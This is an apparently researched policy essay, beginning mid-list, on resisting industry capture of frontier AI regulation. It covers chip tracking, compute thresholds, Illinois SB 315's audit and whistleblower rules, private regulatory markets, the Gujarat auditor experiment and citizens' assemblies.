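- Governments would find out who holds large stocks of AI chips, and require new chips to report their location through a mechanism that owners cannot switch off. Small buyers would mostly rent computing power from large data centres, which are easier to track.
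- Export controls on chipmaking equipment would keep production concentrated in a few places.
- Governments would support research on hardware that can tell whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one.
- Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and chip stocks. Inspectors might also be based permanently at the companies, as they are at US nuclear power stations.
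- The US and China would start exchanging information about data centres and capabilities, to build the trust they would need to inspect each other later.

The timing matters because it is much easier to stop people from training a dangerous model than from using one. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. No developer can yet prove that it has deleted every copy, and officials may also get no clear warning.

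An early law can still fail for lack of money. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball notes that the US bureau in charge of export controls on AI chips lacked the funding to enforce them properly, even though both parties often supported the controls. Opponents who lost a vote on a reporting law could try to keep the agency enforcing it short of staff, which would attract much less attention than repeal.

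Early rules may also be mistaken and hard to undo. The Biden administration's chip controls began in October 2022 with a narrow range of products. Smugglers and other buyers evaded them, and within about two years officials were trying to regulate large data centres worldwide. Ball thinks the controls worked reasonably well but also pushed China to invest more in its own chip industry, which could eventually make the controls useless. The Trump administration dropped the worldwide rule in May 2025, but it could not undo China's investment.

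This objection is strongest against monitoring hardware. Ball warns that a chip that let officials inspect its computations would have a built-in security weakness, and manufacturers could not easily remove it from chips they had already sold. A duty to report costs companies much less, and a legislature can repeal it. Legislators could also make an early law expire after, say, five years. That would make mistakes easier to correct, but opponents could end a good law just by blocking its renewal.

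### Fixed thresholds and automatic duties

Lobbyists cannot persuade an official to change a decision that is already fixed in law. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, officials chose the company and the timing. Illinois's SB 315 leaves officials much less choice. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers also pay the state agency's costs of administering the law, which makes it harder for legislators to weaken the law by cutting the agency's budget.

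The law still leaves some room for discretion. The 72 hours start only when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and developers decide what to black out of the documents they publish. Only the state attorney general can sue, so a company that breaks the law may need to persuade just one elected official not to. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even $3 million is less than 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue.

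Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, far below the threshold. Ball notes that a threshold can also become too broad as the industry advances, covering smaller companies that may be unable to comply. Ball would therefore regulate companies instead of individual models. The revenue test in SB 315 partly does this, but it exempts a new company with little revenue from the heaviest duties, however dangerous its model is.

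A legislature could let an agency update the threshold, but companies would then lobby the agency. The legislature could instead write a formula into the law, such as cutting the threshold by two-thirds every year. Companies would then have no official to lobby, but if progress sped up, the legislature would have to pass another law to correct the formula.

### Several governments and courts

A bill that must pass five stages is easy to block because its opponents need to win at only one of them. When several governments can each act alone, opponents have to win in every one. Suppose an AI company wants to prevent any state from requiring safety audits, and has a 50% chance of winning over each state government that considers the idea. If the states decide independently, the company's chance of winning over all n of them is 0.5^n.

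States' decisions may not be independent, however. Their legislators might ask the same chatbot for advice or see the same national advertising campaign. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of winning over every state at once through a shared influence. If that fails, it has a 37.5% chance in each state, so its overall chance in any one state is still 50%. Its chance of winning over all n states is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375^n.

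| Number of states | Chance of winning over all, if independent | Chance with a shared influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

If the same influence reaches every state, adding more states never brings the company's chance below 20%. Differences between the states, such as separate expert staff or AI tools from different suppliers, would help more. States also copy one another's laws, as Illinois did when it modelled its law on California's and New York's. All three use the same thresholds, so the laws will go out of date together.

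The audit requirement shows how a single state can matter. New York dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois then adopted it, over the opposition of several technology trade groups but with the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

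Congress could end this arrangement by overriding every state law at once, so companies have good reason to focus their lobbying there. Illinois has similarly barred its own cities from regulating AI. SB 315 lets developers follow a federal rule instead, but only if the state agency finds that the rule is at least roughly as strict and requires audits.

Courts add many more decision-makers. If people harmed by AI can sue, a company has to defend itself before different judges and juries, and it cannot lobby jurors in advance because they have not been chosen yet. Ball regards the randomness of juries as a weakness. Juries award very different sums for similar harms, and people with no special knowledge of AI would set some of its first safety standards. Lawsuits are also expensive, and only about half of the compensation reaches victims.

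Having several independent decision-makers makes bad rules harder to block, as well as good ones. If each of 50 states had an independent 5% chance of passing a seriously mistaken AI law, the chance that at least one would pass such a law would be 92%. If developers then changed their products everywhere to comply, the mistake would harm the whole country. Having several decision-makers also doesn't help with the international restraint that Barnett has in mind, because a company could block it by winning over any one major power.

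### Private regulators with a public licence

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments decide what regulation should achieve and leave the methods to competing private firms. For self-driving cars, it might work like this:

1. The government sets a maximum accident rate.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and show that their methods can meet it.
3. Every car company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which might use its own AI to look for dangerous driving in the company's data.
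4. The government tracks accidents, and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients have too many.

Elected governments would still make the political choice about how much risk is acceptable. Private regulators that can pay for scarce experts would do the technical work, and government staff might supervise five or ten of these regulators instead of 1,000 companies. A company that won over its own regulator would not weaken the rules for everyone else, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose any cheating.

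But companies would choose and pay their own regulators, who could attract business by being lenient. Wei and colleagues list influence over private regulators as a separate channel of capture. Hadfield and Clark, who had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, acknowledge the danger and write that regulation is "only as good as the capacity and willingness of governments to regulate". They point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight, and to the underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

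The proposal would be hardest to apply to frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark note that competition may fail if an industry has only two or three companies. With six developers and three regulators, each regulator might have two clients, and losing one would halve its income. The regulators' results would also be difficult to compare. Car accidents are common enough to count, but if the aim is to prevent a rare catastrophe, a strict regulator and a careless one might both report none for years.

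### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball adapts this idea to frontier developers and makes it voluntary. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer that met one body's standards and passed its yearly audits could not be sued for harm caused by customers who misused its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

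Ball's defence against lenient certifiers is collective punishment. If two developers choose the most lenient certifier and a model from one of them causes a disaster, the commission could revoke the certifier's licence, and both developers would lose their protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known for laxity.

The commission would be the obvious place to apply political pressure. Ball limits what lobbyists could gain there by giving it no general power to write rules. However, if one private body certified the three largest developers, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose all three to lawsuits. The companies could argue, perhaps correctly, that the economy depended on them.

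Victims also have reason to object. Under this plan they would give up the right to sue over customer misuse in exchange for standards they had no part in writing. If the certifier was too friendly with the developer, victims might get neither good standards nor compensation. Ball suggests that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Certifiers might also have to limit hiring from the industry and make staff sell their shares in AI companies.

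### Who chooses the auditor

Both private schemes rely on people who check the companies, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these checkers' terms of employment matter. Industrial plants there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared the auditors' figures with independent measurements in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do in full, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests.

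The researchers then changed the system for 233 of the 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had independent engineers recheck a fifth of their readings. In the second year they also paid bonuses for accuracy. False reports that a plant met pollution limits fell by 80%, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The researchers made several changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

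SB 315 is closer to Gujarat's old system. From 2028, each large developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The law bans payments that depend on the result and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient. Illinois could fix this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that developers finance. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same chimney again.

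The audit is also narrow. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, it checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not whether its safeguards are good enough. A company can therefore make the audit easier by promising less. The trade groups argued that any audit was premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed methods. Qualified auditors will probably be scarce at first, but the requirement gives firms a reason to train more, and they have until 2028 to do it. Outside audits also have a precedent in technology regulation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms.

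Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest rules to stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to audit the auditors. They also define four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not feasible yet.

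Without such rules, the label "independent" may mean little. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the voluntary White House accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the experience in Gujarat suggests the question is a good one.

### Experts and insiders

Auditors learn only what their task covers, so governments also need sources of knowledge that companies do not control. Wei and colleagues recommend public computing facilities for AI research, research funding from outside the industry, and better pay and training for regulators. If a company said that a safety test would be too slow to be practical, a university with its own computers could try the test on an openly available model. The university could not check claims about the company's unreleased models without access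 to them, and even a well-funded public facility would probably have far less computing power than a leading developer.

Legislators would still set the budget. A company that disliked a laboratory's findings could lobby to cut the laboratory's funding, or make it dependent on the company by offering free computing power. Long-term grants from several sources would make both tactics harder. Private donors could provide some of the money, though they also have views about AI policy.

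Employees may know about a danger long before outsiders do. SB 315 bars retaliation against employees who report dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These protections cover only employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

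A whistleblower's report also has to reach someone who will act on it. The version of the bill that the Illinois General Assembly published before final passage exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption protects trade secrets and the people who come forward, but the public might never find out if an official ignored a warning. Sending each report to two separate offices would reduce that risk.

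### Citizens' assemblies

Governments can also consult a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence and recommend policies. Members have no political career to lose, and lobbyists cannot cultivate them for years beforehand or finance their re-election. Lobbyists can still try to influence which experts the assembly hears, and members may be easier for a chatbot to persuade than specialists are.

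There is little direct evidence that citizens' assemblies resist lobbying better than legislatures do, and a government can ignore what they recommend. In 2020 a French assembly of 150 people made 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly on AI would have more influence if the law required a public vote on its recommendations, though companies could then campaign to sway voters.
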